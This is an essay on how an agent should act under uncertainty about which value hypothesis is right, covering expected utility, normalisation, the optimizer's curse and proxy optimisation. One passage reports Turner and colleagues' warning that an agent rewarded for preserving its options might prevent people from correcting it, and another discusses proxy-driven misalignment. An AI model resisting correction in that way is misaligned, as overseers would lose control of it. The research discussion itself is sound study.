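*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) analyses a related case, in which a robot divides a resource between two people to widen their choices. If each person's choices grow with diminishing returns, an equal split is always best. If returns increase strongly enough, the robot may give one person most or all of the resource. Mildly increasing returns need not have this effect, because the robot's objective penalises inequality. V has no such penalty, so if returns increase over the whole range, even mildly, the maximiser puts all its effort into one value.

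### Options that serve both hypotheses

In the earlier table of grants, solar power for the hospitals had the highest V because it scored 9 on both hypotheses. Armstrong gives his robot similar options in the form of extra squares. In one version there are two compromise squares, each of which pays something whichever hypothesis is right. In another there are two antagonistic squares, each of which pays more than the original squares under one hypothesis and takes points away under the other. With p = 0.501, the squares compare as follows:

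| Square | U1 | U2 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.499 |
| Compromise, leaning to U1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6002 |
| Compromise, leaning to U2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5998 |
| Antagonistic, favouring U1 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.7016 |
| Antagonistic, favouring U2 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6984 |

When the compromise squares are available, the robot goes to the one that favours U1 and stays there. It never divides its time, but it earns at least half a point per turn whichever hypothesis is right. It would prefer the left square only if p exceeded 0.625, the credence at which the left square's expected score, p, equals the compromise square's, 0.7p + 0.5(1−p). The robot still switches abruptly at p = 0.5. At p = 0.499 it goes to the other compromise square, but U2's score then rises from 0.5 to 0.7 instead of from 0 to 1.

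A compromise can be mediocre on both hypotheses and still be the best choice. In a near-tie, V is roughly the average of a square's two scores, so a square beats the left square if its scores add up to slightly more than 1. A square that scored 0.6 and 0.45 would have a V of about 0.525.

When the antagonistic squares are available instead, the robot goes to the one that favours U1, and U2 scores less than it would have if the robot had done nothing. The two scores there add up to 1.4, compared with 1.2 for the compromise squares, so a robot with access to all six squares would still choose the antagonistic one. An agent that maximises V takes a compromise only when it has the highest weighted total. If the robot could jump between the two antagonistic squares and spent half its turns on each, it would average 0.7 on both hypotheses, and V would be only 0.0016 lower than if it stayed on the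 square that favours U1. Staying there lowers U2 from 0.7 to −0.1.

Armstrong relates these cases to the shape of the Pareto frontier. The compromise squares push the middle of the frontier outwards, beyond the straight line between left and right. Diminishing returns also push it outwards, but in a smooth curve. At a = 0.5 the donor's scores are U1 = √x and U2 = √(1−x), whose squares add up to 1, so her frontier is a quarter of a circle. V is highest at the point on it where the ratio of U1 to U2 equals p/(1−p), and this point moves gradually as p changes. The antagonistic squares are the ends of another straight frontier, so the best choice still jumps from one end to the other, and the jump is larger than before.

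Armstrong thinks flat frontiers are more common when hypotheses are opposed in content than when they only compete for resources. His example is an agent torn between keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, on which only the reduction of suffering matters. Competition for resources also gives a flat frontier when returns are linear, as with the donor's two charities, but diminishing returns curve it. Diminishing returns curve the frontier much less when success on one hypothesis counts as harm on the other.

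Options that do well on every hypothesis also become harder to find as the agent considers more hypotheses. MacAskill and colleagues discuss vegetarianism, which several philosophers had presented as the safe choice for anyone unsure whether animals matter. If animals matter, eating meat is seriously wrong, and if they don't, a vegetarian loses only some pleasure. But on some views it is good to bring happy animals into existence, and buying meat from well-kept animals does that. A restricted diet can also take time and money that might have saved lives in poor countries. An agent who gives these views some credence faces a moral risk with either diet.

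Sometimes a compromise exists that the agent has not noticed. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange and see no advantage in dividing it rather than fighting for it. On reflection, the arborist realises that he wants the seeds and the baker realises that she wants the rind, so they can divide the orange to suit them both. London and Mohseni model this reflection as breaking a coarse option into finer ones, and prove that it has positive expected utility under quite general conditions. The example involves two people, but a donor could do the same with two hypotheses. If she asks what exactly she values about health and about future generations, she may find a grant for cleaner cooking stoves, which reduce both lung disease and emissions. The gain would still have to be worth the time she spent thinking.

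### Waiting for an answer

In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to the assumption that the robot can never learn which hypothesis is correct. He thinks an agent must be able to gather information about its true goal. If it can, he argues, optimising either the most likely hypothesis or the credence-weighted average is almost always a worse plan than gathering that information. Armstrong agrees that things will go wrong if an agent in a learning process acts as though it were not in one.

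The objection is strongest when a choice is irreversible. Suppose the donor can make only one gift. If she gives to health now, V is 0.51. If she waits, she will learn the truth and give everything to the right cause, but a later gift does only d times as much good as one made today. Waiting therefore has a value of d, so she should wait whenever d is above 0.51. If the gift loses 5% of its value with each year of delay, she should wait up to 13 years for the answer. If her credence in health were 0.9, she should wait no more than two. An agent has most to gain from delay when the two values are nearly tied, which is also when the all-in choice looks most arbitrary.

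Waiting can be worthwhile even if the answer is uncertain. If the donor expects advice that will be right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8d, and she should wait if d is above about 0.64. But advice right only 50.5% of the time is useless to her, because even if it favoured future generations, her credence in the health hypothesis would fall only from 0.51 to 0.505, and she would still give everything to health.

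MacAskill and colleagues point out that information has expected value only if it might change what the agent does. In their example, the head of a foundation can spend $10 million on malaria nets or on campaigns to free hens from cages. She is 99% sure that cage-free conditions have no moral value, but if they do have value, the campaigns would do 38 times as much good as the nets. Without further information, she should buy nets. If she could learn the truth first, each dollar would do on average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 38 = 1.37 times as much good as a dollar spent on nets, so she should be willing to spend up to 27% of her budget on finding out.

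By the same reasoning, the donor with p = 0.51 should be willing to spend up to 49% of her money on finding out which cause is right, because a pound given with that knowledge is worth 1 and a pound given without it has an expected value of 0.51. Both spending limits assume that a conclusive answer can be bought, but none is available. MacAskill and his co-authors accept that moral information is almost always imperfect, and the credences in their foundation example are invented. Still, the all-in rule, applied to the whole problem, may imply that the donor should spend a large part of her money on information rather than on either charity.

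The prospect of learning does not always change what an agent should do now. Suppose the donor receives a new budget each January and must spend it by December, and other people's research will gradually settle the question regardless of what she funds. This year's gift affects neither next year's budget nor what she will know by then. She should give everything to the cause favoured by whichever hypothesis leads this year, and switch if the other takes the lead. She will probably end up supporting the right cause, but until then she spends each year's budget as she would if she expected to learn nothing more.

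Learning affects the present choice only if that choice changes what the agent will later be able to do, or what it will find out. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove a theorem about the first of these possibilities. An AI assistant does not know its true reward function, and at some random time a person will tell it. Until then it has no way of finding out. Turner and colleagues show that its expected score is the sum of two parts, namely the average reward it collects before the correction and its ability, from wherever it has got to, to pursue the true goal afterwards. If the chance of correction is q at every step, the assistant should act as if each situation s were worth

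R′(s) = (1−q)·R̄(s) + q·V*(s)

Here R̄(s) is the credence-weighted reward in s, and V*(s) is the average, over the possible reward functions, of the most the agent could earn from s onwards if it knew which function was correct. The agent should also discount later steps by an extra factor of 1−q. If V* were the same in every state, or if correction were infinitely far off, maximising the credence-weighted reward would be enough. The donor with the yearly budget is an example of the first case, since nothing she funds this year limits what she can fund next year.

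Armstrong's robot is another example, or nearly so. Suppose someone may tell it at any moment whether U1 or U2 is right. The robot should still go left rather than wait on the centre square. From the centre it needs one move whichever is right. From the left square it needs no moves if U1 is right and two if U2 is right, which averages about one. The centre is therefore no closer to the right square on average, and the left square yields 0.501 per turn while the robot waits.

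This would change if the doors locked, so that the robot could never leave the left or right square once it had entered. Going in early would then prevent it from acting on the truth if it learned it later. With γ = 0.99, it should wait in the centre, earning nothing, whenever its chance of learning the truth is above about 1% per turn. Shah's objection therefore applies fully to choices that are hard to undo, but is much weaker against choices that the agent can easily revise.

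Turner and colleagues also ran experiments in two small grid worlds, correcting the agent at step 10 of 20. They compared an agent that maximised its stated reward with one that was penalised for changing its ability to pursue other goals. On 1,000 randomly generated true goals, the penalised agent did better 78% of the time in a world where the direct route pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner. In a world where the hazard was bumping into a person who paced back and forth, it did better only 49% of the time, although its average score was slightly higher. Turner and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They also warn that an agent rewarded for staying able to pursue goals might protect that ability by preventing people from correcting it. Their theorem excludes this by assuming that the timing of the correction does not depend on what the agent does.

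### Learning by trying

An agent's choices can also affect what it learns. A doctor who never prescribes a drug learns nothing about how well it works on her patients, so it can be worth trying an option that looks slightly worse. Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a series of essays on decision rules that give weight to more than one party or hypothesis, recommends Thompson sampling for such cases. At each step, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with chances equal to its credences, does whatever would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates its credences on the result. An agent with p = 0.51 would follow U1 on about 51% of its steps until the evidence changed its credences, so it would divide its effort over time while pursuing only one value at each step.

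In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, an essay from the series, Garrabrant compares Thompson sampling with maximising expected reward one day at a time. He imagines a false hypothesis that is right about almost everything but predicts that wolves will eat anyone who takes a certain action. An agent that maximises expected reward each day and gives this hypothesis enough credence will never take the action, so it will never discover that there are no wolves. Experimenting at random on a fixed fraction of days would reveal the truth, but the agent would go on making random mistakes forever. Experimenting less and less often can fail too. If the hypothesis predicts wolves only on days whose number is a power of 2, the agent may never test it on one of those days. A Thompson sampler that gives the true hypothesis some credence takes the right action with a probability that converges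 to 1. It explores only when its hypotheses disagree about what to do.

The maximiser here looks only one day ahead. One that planned further could count what it would learn as a benefit, and would experiment when the information was worth more than the reward it gave up. So the example is an argument against short-sightedness more than against expected utility. But planning far ahead is often too hard to compute, which is one reason to use a simple technique that works well in practice, such as Thompson sampling. It is less clear why Thompson sampling works so well. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, write that exactly how it balances exploring against exploiting "remains a mystery", and set out to explain it.

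Garrabrant assumes that the agent knows its goal and gets good feedback on its progress. The donor has neither advantage. If she gives to climate for a year, she may learn how much damage her money averted, but not whether averting it mattered more than preventing malaria. She would therefore learn nothing about that question from Thompson sampling, and would follow U1 with probability p and U2 with probability 1−p indefinitely. Her V would average p² + (1−p)², or 0.5002, compared with 0.51 for the all-in choice.

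A comment on *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* illustrates another problem with a suitcase that has a six-digit lock. A correct guess is worth 10, a wrong guess 1 and passing 9. Passing is the sensible choice, but a Thompson sampler never passes, because whatever the combination is, guessing it would be better than passing. Garrabrant accepts that picking the best action under each hypothesis is separate from sharing choices among hypotheses, and says he combines them because the result has good long-run guarantees. The weakness matters whenever a compromise is available. Given the grants in the earlier table, a Thompson sampler would choose the coal power 51% of the time and closure without replacement 49% of the time, for an average V of 0.004. It would never choose the solar power, which has a V of 9.

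## How errors decide which hypothesis is sacrificed

The donor gives everything to health because her credence in the health hypothesis is 0.51. The gift does good only if that hypothesis is right, and her credence may be mistaken. Suppose she faces many such choices, each between a different pair of rival hypotheses, and let q be the fraction of them in which the leading hypothesis is right. With linear returns and equal stakes, giving everything to the leading hypothesis scores q on average, while an even split always scores 0.5. If q is below 0.5, the even split does better by 0.5 − q on average.

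Her confidence does not affect this result. If she is 99% sure of every leading hypothesis and only a fifth of them are right, she expects to average 0.99 but averages 0.2. If her credences are calibrated, q equals her average credence in the leading hypotheses. With two hypotheses, that average is at least one half, so going all-in does at least as well as splitting.

When q = 0.499, going all-in loses 0.001 per choice, or one whole budget's worth of good over 1,000 choices. When q = 0.2, it loses 0.3 per choice, or 300 budgets' worth. Random errors near a tie can cause only losses of the first kind. Suppose a perfect assessment of the evidence would always give credences of 0.51 and 0.49, but random slips reverse the order in a fraction e of cases. Then

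q = (1−e)·0.51 + e·0.49

If e is 1/2, q is 0.5, and the donor does no better than tossing a coin. Even if she reverses the order every time, q is 0.49. For q to be 0.2, a perfect assessment would have to give the hypotheses she ranks second an average credence of 0.8. Her choices would then look like near-ties only because a systematic error counts against the hypotheses that are usually right.

### A preference for simple hypotheses

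Armstrong expects this kind of error when an AI system learns what people want. Learning methods usually favour simple hypotheses, explicitly or implicitly, and people's real goals are probably complicated. The correct hypothesis may therefore get less credence than a simpler one that leaves out something important.

A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) in its description. Suppose the future-generations hypothesis takes two more bits to describe than the health hypothesis, because it must also specify how to weigh people who do not yet exist. The starting odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of health. If the donor's evidence is three times as likely under the future-generations hypothesis, the odds become 4 to 3, and health leads with a credence of 0.57. Without the penalty, its credence would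 be 0.25. If description length has no bearing on which hypothesis is right, the leading hypothesis in cases like this one is right only a quarter of the time, and the all-in allocation loses 0.25.

Some penalty for length is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many possible hypotheses and their probabilities must add up to 1, so all but a few of the long ones must receive very little. This applies to each long hypothesis separately, and it does not show that the truth is probably short, because there are far more long hypotheses than short ones. Simple theories have a record of successful predictions in science, but value hypotheses have no such record, and anyone who lists what they care about will find that the list is long. Many moral philosophers count simplicity in a theory's favour, so the penalty is more clearly a mistake when applied to hypotheses about what a person wants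 than to hypotheses about what is morally right.

A learner can also make the more specific systematic error of treating means as ends. People often want something, such as money, mainly for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that an agent that learns from human choices can learn a goal that mixes what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. Optimising that goal leads to severe misalignment even when the mixing is slight.

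### The size of the units

When the stakes are unequal, the donor should fund health only if p·s1 > (1−p)·s2. Here s1 is the good the whole budget does for health if U1 is right, and s2 is the good it does for future generations if U2 is right. The donor should therefore fund health as long as s2/s1 is below p/(1−p). The table gives this limit for several credences.

| Credence in U1 | U1 gets the budget while s2/s1 is below |
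|---|---|
| 0.501 | 1.004 |
| 0.51 | 1.04 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 |

At p = 0.501, a change of about 0.4% in the relative units moves the whole budget from one cause to the other. Nobody can compare malaria prevented now with climate damage averted next century to within 0.4%, so in a near-tie this close, the choice of units determines which cause gets the budget.

A small error in the units does little harm, and the same is true of a small error in credence. If s2 is really 1.01 and the donor treats it as 1, she loses 0.499 × 1.01 − 0.501, or about 0.003. But comparisons between moral theories can be wrong by much more than 1%. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord discuss total and average utilitarianism in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. If an agent assumes that the two theories assign the same stakes in a world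 with one inhabitant, she will follow the total view in almost every real choice, even if she thinks it much less probable. If she assumes instead that they assign the same stakes in a world of 10^100 people, she will almost always follow the average view.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore derive a common scale from the pattern of each hypothesis's own scores, a procedure they call normalisation. Range normalisation rescales the scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same under every hypothesis. Variance normalisation divides each hypothesis's scores by their standard deviation, so that their spread around the average is the same under every hypothesis.

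One objection to range normalisation comes from cases like the following. An agent has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. The absolutist theory classes nearly every option as either permissible or forbidden, so a single lie covers its whole range. Range normalisation therefore makes the lie as bad on that theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. The agent must tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%.

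Variance normalisation reduces the weight of theories that divide options into two extreme groups. Suppose the donor may face ten grants over her life, each equally likely.

| Grant | U1 | U2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1 | 0 |
| Sea wall | 0 | 1 |
| Four other grants | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four other grants | 0 | 0.5 |

Both hypotheses have a range of 1, so range normalisation does not change the scores. The standard deviation is 0.5 under U1 and about 0.22 under U2, so variance normalisation gives U2's units 2.24 times the weight of U1's. If only the clinic and the sea wall are open this year, range normalisation favours the clinic when p is above 0.5, while variance normalisation favours it only when p is above 0.69. A donor whose credence p is between 0.5 and 0.69 will therefore move her whole budget from the clinic to the sea wall if she switches from range to variance normalisation.

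Neither method is neutral, because making one measure of spread equal generally leaves the others unequal. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors judge the methods by a "principle of equal say", on which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. They make the principle precise in two ways. Variance normalisation follows from reasonable assumptions on both versions, and range normalisation on only one, so they tentatively prefer variance. But equal influence may not be the right aim. They acknowledge that if little is at stake according to a theory, perhaps the agent's calculation should reflect that. The three of them disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

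Variance normalisation also depends on which options the agent counts. If the donor counts each of the eight middling grants twice, perhaps because each comes in two sizes, U2's standard deviation falls to 0.17 and the clinic wins only when p is above 0.75. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors would weight the options by the agent's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities she would assign before any evidence. Hardly anyone could say what those probabilities are, but the authors reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, rather than offering a procedure that people could follow.

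An agent could avoid this problem by normalising only over the available options, but then no choice could have higher stakes under one hypothesis than under another. With just two options, she would always follow the more probable hypothesis, even if the other had a thousand times as much at stake. Her choices could also be cyclic. Suppose the donor has a credence of about one third in each of three hypotheses. From best to worst, the first ranks three grants A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three hypotheses favour the same grant in each pair, so she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Gustafsson adds that variance normalisation, like My Favourite Theory, can lead an agent through a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory she takes seriously.

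### Hypotheses that are easy to satisfy

Suppose the donor has a credence of 0.6 that what matters is how well people's lives go, and 0.4 that what matters is how satisfied they report being. A pound adds one unit of the first good or five units of the second. The expected value of a pound is 0.6 if she spends it on the first and 2 if she spends it on the second, so she should spend everything on raising reported satisfaction, even though that hypothesis is less probable.

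If the units are right, she has made no mistake, because money really does more expected good there. But the size of the units may come from the questionnaire, for example from a ten-point scale on which small kindnesses raise people's answers. Armstrong suggests rescaling all the hypotheses, which he thinks would remove the problem but introduce small distortions. If the best attainable score is set to 1 under both hypotheses, better lives win by 0.6 to 0.4. However, rescaling also removes any real difference in how much good the money could do, and the ten grants show that the distortion need not be small.

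When an agent picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is usually too high, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. If three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The effect shrinks when the true values differ, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction shows. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the average excess falls to 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98% of the time.

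Disappointment is therefore greatest when the options are exactly tied, even though the agent loses nothing by picking any one of them. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on the same problem in randomised experiments, distinguishes the overestimate from regret, which is zero whenever the agent picks the truly best option. The curse leads to worse choices when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the donor compares a well-studied grant, which she knows is worth 1, with thirty speculative grants that are worth nothing but whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest speculative estimate averages about 2, and at least one exceeds 1 in 99% of cases, so she will almost always fund a worthless grant.

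The same can happen with value hypotheses. If an agent guesses the stakes under many of them, the one with the highest product of credence and stakes will tend to be one whose stakes she has overestimated. Adding speculative hypotheses makes this worse.

The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average for options of its kind. If true values vary around that average with variance s² and the errors have variance e², the agent should keep a fraction s²/(s²+e²) of each estimate's distance from the average. If the donor knows that the true values of speculative grants average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, she should keep 0.25/(0.25+1), or one fifth. An estimate of 2 then becomes 0.4, and she funds the well-studied grant.

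Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test. They also scored the instructions on 600 separate items not used for selection. With 16 test items, the final version's test score exceeded its accuracy on the separate items by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 test items. In one check with 16 items, shrinking reduced the average overstatement from 5 points to 0.6. But when Hu and Tang used a similar correction to decide which versions to keep, the models did no better over whole runs than when they kept whatever scored best.

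### When the true hypothesis is missing

The donor considers only health and future generations. If what matters most is the suffering of farm animals, and neither of her charities affects it, then the all-in allocation and the even split both score 0, whatever the value of p. Armstrong thinks missing hypotheses are probably the most important problem in this area.

Sharing can help if the truth isn't among the listed hypotheses but lies between them. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine an assistant booking a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually picked cheaper ones. The options cost $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5, $6 for 2 and $9 for 1. The $1 flight is best if she cares much more about price than time, and the $9 flight is best if the reverse is true. But she may want a balance,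 which would make one of the middle flights best. Krasheninnikov and his co-authors argue that the assistant should give some probability to the intermediate trade-offs and ask Alice before booking.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that optimises an incomplete account of what a person values. The person's utility rises with every attribute of the world's state, but the person gives the robot a proxy goal that includes only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

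Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. If no attribute can fall below 0, the best state has each attribute at 5, for a utility of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the robot raises each of them to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to 0, for a utility of 14.1.

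An agent with several value hypotheses faces the same problem if they all omit an attribute that matters. V is then also an incomplete proxy, whatever the agent's credences. If the donor's two hypotheses both give no weight to wild species, she will sacrifice wild species whenever doing so frees money for either cause, however she divides the money between them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns how bad the result can be. Its condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either infeasible or bad. They prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can eventually push utility below any chosen level, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer's rough summary was that an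 optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth makes a related criticism from philosophy. He argues that compactness is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the minimums are low enough. In his example, happiness x and beauty y are both at least 0, 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, and true utility is x + y. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. Utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the robot starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases. He also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and an incomplete proxy can do harm even when utility has such a limit.

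Neth proposes two simpler conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best attainable state keeps at least one unmentioned attribute above its minimum, so maximising the proxy never leads to a best state. Under Actual Balance, some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and any state that reduced it to the minimum would be worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they began. Neither condition requires that things can get arbitrarily bad. Actual Balance explains the harm better because it compares the result with today's state, whereas under Minimal Balance alone, maximising the proxy may still improve on that state. Both conditions apply only to the long run and don't specify how soon the harm begins.

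Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the robot does no such damage if it leaves all unmentioned attributes unchanged, and that people can also prevent damage by replacing the proxy often enough. Neth objects that both remedies may require measuring the attributes that were too hard to measure. He suggests stopping whenever things seem to get worse, which requires less information. Even this rule is of little use to the donor, because she is also unsure whether things are getting worse.

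An agent can also guard against hypotheses it has not listed by preparing for the worst case. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies this approach to every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. This covers infinitely many hypotheses, but it guarantees nothing if the actual correlation is weaker than the agent assumes.

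### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

The same formula applies far from a near-tie, as in the last row of the table of limits. An agent who is 99.9999% sure of U1 should follow U2 if there is more than 999,999 times as much at stake under U2. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors give the example of someone who is 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism and has 0.0001% credence in a theory on which nobody may lie unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If both theories put the same value on saving a life, she may lie only to save at least 10^94 people, even though under utilitarianism she should lie to save one.

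Near-ties are far more sensitive to errors than fanatical cases. At p = 0.501, an error of half a percent in the units can reverse the choice. In the lying example, the agent could make her credence in the strict theory a million times smaller and still have to tell the truth unless the lie saved at least 10^88 people. More accurate credences will not change her choice unless they fall about as fast as the stakes rise. A principle that credence in a theory must shrink in proportion to the stakes it assigns would ensure this, but it looks ad hoc without an independent reason to think that theories with high stakes are less likely to be true.

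Diminishing returns do little to prevent one hypothesis from being sacrificed. Suppose the donor has a one-in-a-million credence in a hypothesis under which a given effect matters a billion times as much as it does under the rival hypothesis. The first hypothesis then has about 1,000 times its rival's weight in V. At a = 0.5, the earlier formula squares this ratio, so the rival gets about a millionth of the budget.

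Normalisation can reduce the stakes directly. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors favour variance normalisation partly because it would shrink the units of a theory on which enormous amounts are usually at stake. Range normalisation fails in the case of the murderer at the door, and bargaining between theories limits fanaticism only partly. A rule that shrinks stakes may also shrink real ones. If a theory that assigns enormous stakes is correct, an agent who gives it only an equal say will ignore most of what matters. The same problem arises with uncertain facts, for example when a stranger offers a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion lives, so it is not specific to applying expected utility to values.

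### Correcting the inputs or changing the rule

A defender of expected utility can answer that all these errors are in the inputs, so the donor should find better credences and units and keep the rule. If she learns that her leading hypotheses are right only 20% of the time, she should follow the ones she ranks second, which averages 0.8, whereas an even split still averages 0.5. If she thinks q, the rate at which her leading hypotheses are right, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9, its average is 0.55, and she should keep following the leader. With linear returns, and as long as one of the listed hypotheses is right, the better all-in choice averages at least 0.5 whatever the average of q, so the possibility of error never makes an even split better on average. It gives her a reason to split only if she also dislikes the risk of a bad result.

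This reply works best when the agent can identify the direction of an error. She can remove a simplicity penalty from her starting probabilities if she thinks it unjustified, shrink her estimates if she knows how similar options turned out, and add a missing hypothesis once somebody points it out. Armstrong also puts such corrections first. If the ideal goal is likely to have too little credence, he would try to raise its credence, and would force the AI to be even-handed only as a second-best option.

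The correction is harder to make when nobody can check the results. Hu and Tang could measure the overstatement because they had 600 separate test items with known answers. The donor will never see a list of past value hypotheses marked right or wrong, so she cannot calculate q. Even success on past cases would not be enough. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that can be made arbitrarily accurate on past data, yet recommends a treatment with zero actual benefit, because the model is wrong about the option it rates best.

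More evidence can make matters worse if the agent misunderstands how it arose. Krasheninnikov et al. describe another version of Alice, who says that she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. One learning method relies on what she says and assigns a high probability to her wanting toast. Another relies on her behaviour and assigns a high probability to her wanting cake, so at least one of them must be wrong. If an agent multiplies the two sets of probabilities together, as Bayes' rule recommends for independent evidence, every hypothesis gets a very low score from one method or the other, and the final ranking may mean very little. Krasheninnikov et al. instead spread the agent's credence over a wider range of hypotheses. This changes the agent's probabilities but not its rule for choosing actions, and it requires somebody to notice the conflict first.

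For units, the reply depends on whether there is a correct exchange rate to discover. If health and future generations are comparable, a donor who thinks harder may get closer to that rate, and until then she can average over the rates she finds plausible. If the two hypotheses have no common unit, she has nothing to estimate. She can still adopt variance normalisation as a convention, but at a credence of 0.6, that convention moved her whole budget from the clinic to the sea wall.

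## Rules that give every hypothesis a share

Whichever units the donor chooses, maximising V with linear returns still sends her whole budget to one cause. If she cannot accept that, she has to change the rule that combines the scores. Economists, gamblers and computer scientists have proposed several rules that would split her budget between the causes, but the proportions differ, and two of the rules respond in opposite ways to the same change in the stakes.

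### Five rules and one budget

Suppose again that p = 0.51 and returns are linear. Let U1 = x and U2 = s·(1−x), where s is the scale of U2. When s = 1, the scales are equal, and when s = 3, a pound given to climate scores three times as much under U2 as a pound given to health scores under U1.

If the donor maximises expected utility, she again gives everything to one option. The slope of V, p − (1−p)·s, is 0.02 when s is 1, so she sets x = 1. When s is 3, the slope is −0.96, so she sets x = 0.

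Under proportional allocation she simply sets x = p. The logarithmic rule leads to the same division by way of a calculation. The donor takes the logarithm of each score before averaging:

L = p·log x + (1−p)·log(1−x) + (1−p)·log s

The scale appears only in the last term, which is the same for every x, so it cannot affect her choice. Moving a little more money to health raises the first term at a rate of p/x and lowers the second at a rate of (1−p)/(1−x). The two rates are equal when x = p, so she gives 51% to health whatever the scales are. Diminishing returns don't change this if they are the same for both causes, because log(x^a) = a·log x, so a multiplies both terms.

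The rule depends on where each hypothesis puts its zero, which makes no difference when maximising expected utility. If the donor counts climate work that other people already pay for, so that U2 = 1.5 − x, the best x rises to 1.5p, or 0.765. If U2 = 2 − x, she gives everything to health. A donor who uses logarithms does not need to compare units, but she must decide what counts as zero utility under each hypothesis. The same decision arises in Nash bargaining, which maximises a product of gains.

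Maximin, a worst-case rule, maximises the lower of the two scores. As x increases, U1 = x rises and U2 = s·(1−x) falls, so the lower score is highest where the two are equal. Setting x = s·(1−x) gives x = s/(1+s), which is 0.5 when s is 1 and 0.75 when s is 3.

Minimax regret chooses the allocation that makes the largest possible regret as small as it can be, where regret is the gap between what an allocation achieves under a hypothesis and the best the budget could have achieved under it. If U1 is right, the best score is 1 and the regret is 1−x. If U2 is right, the best score is s and the regret is s·x. The larger regret is smallest when 1−x = s·x, which gives x = 1/(1+s). That is 0.5 when s is 1 and 0.25 when s is 3.

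| Rule | Best x, equal scales | V | Best x, U2's scale tripled | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Proportional or logarithmic | 0.51 | 0.5002 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Maximin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minimax regret | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.23 |

The two worst-case rules can recommend different splits because maximin raises the lowest score, while minimax regret reduces the largest shortfall. Suppose the donor is splitting her money evenly when U2's scale triples. The even split now scores 1.5 on U2 and still scores 0.5 on U1, so under maximin she moves money to health until both scores are 0.75. The even split's shortfall is 1.5 if U2 is right and only 0.5 if U1 is right, so under minimax regret she instead moves money to climate until both shortfalls are 0.75.

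Maximin makes sense for the trustee with two sisters, since a sister who gets more out of each pound needs fewer pounds. It is hard to defend for hypotheses, which have no welfare to lose. Higher stakes under U2 are a reason to give climate more, and minimax regret at least does so.

Neither rule uses p, but the donor can make minimax regret depend on it by multiplying each regret by the credence in its hypothesis. The weighted regrets are equal when p·(1−x) = (1−p)·s·x, which gives x = 0.51 with equal scales and x = 0.26 with U2's scale tripled. Each cause therefore receives a share proportional to credence times stakes.

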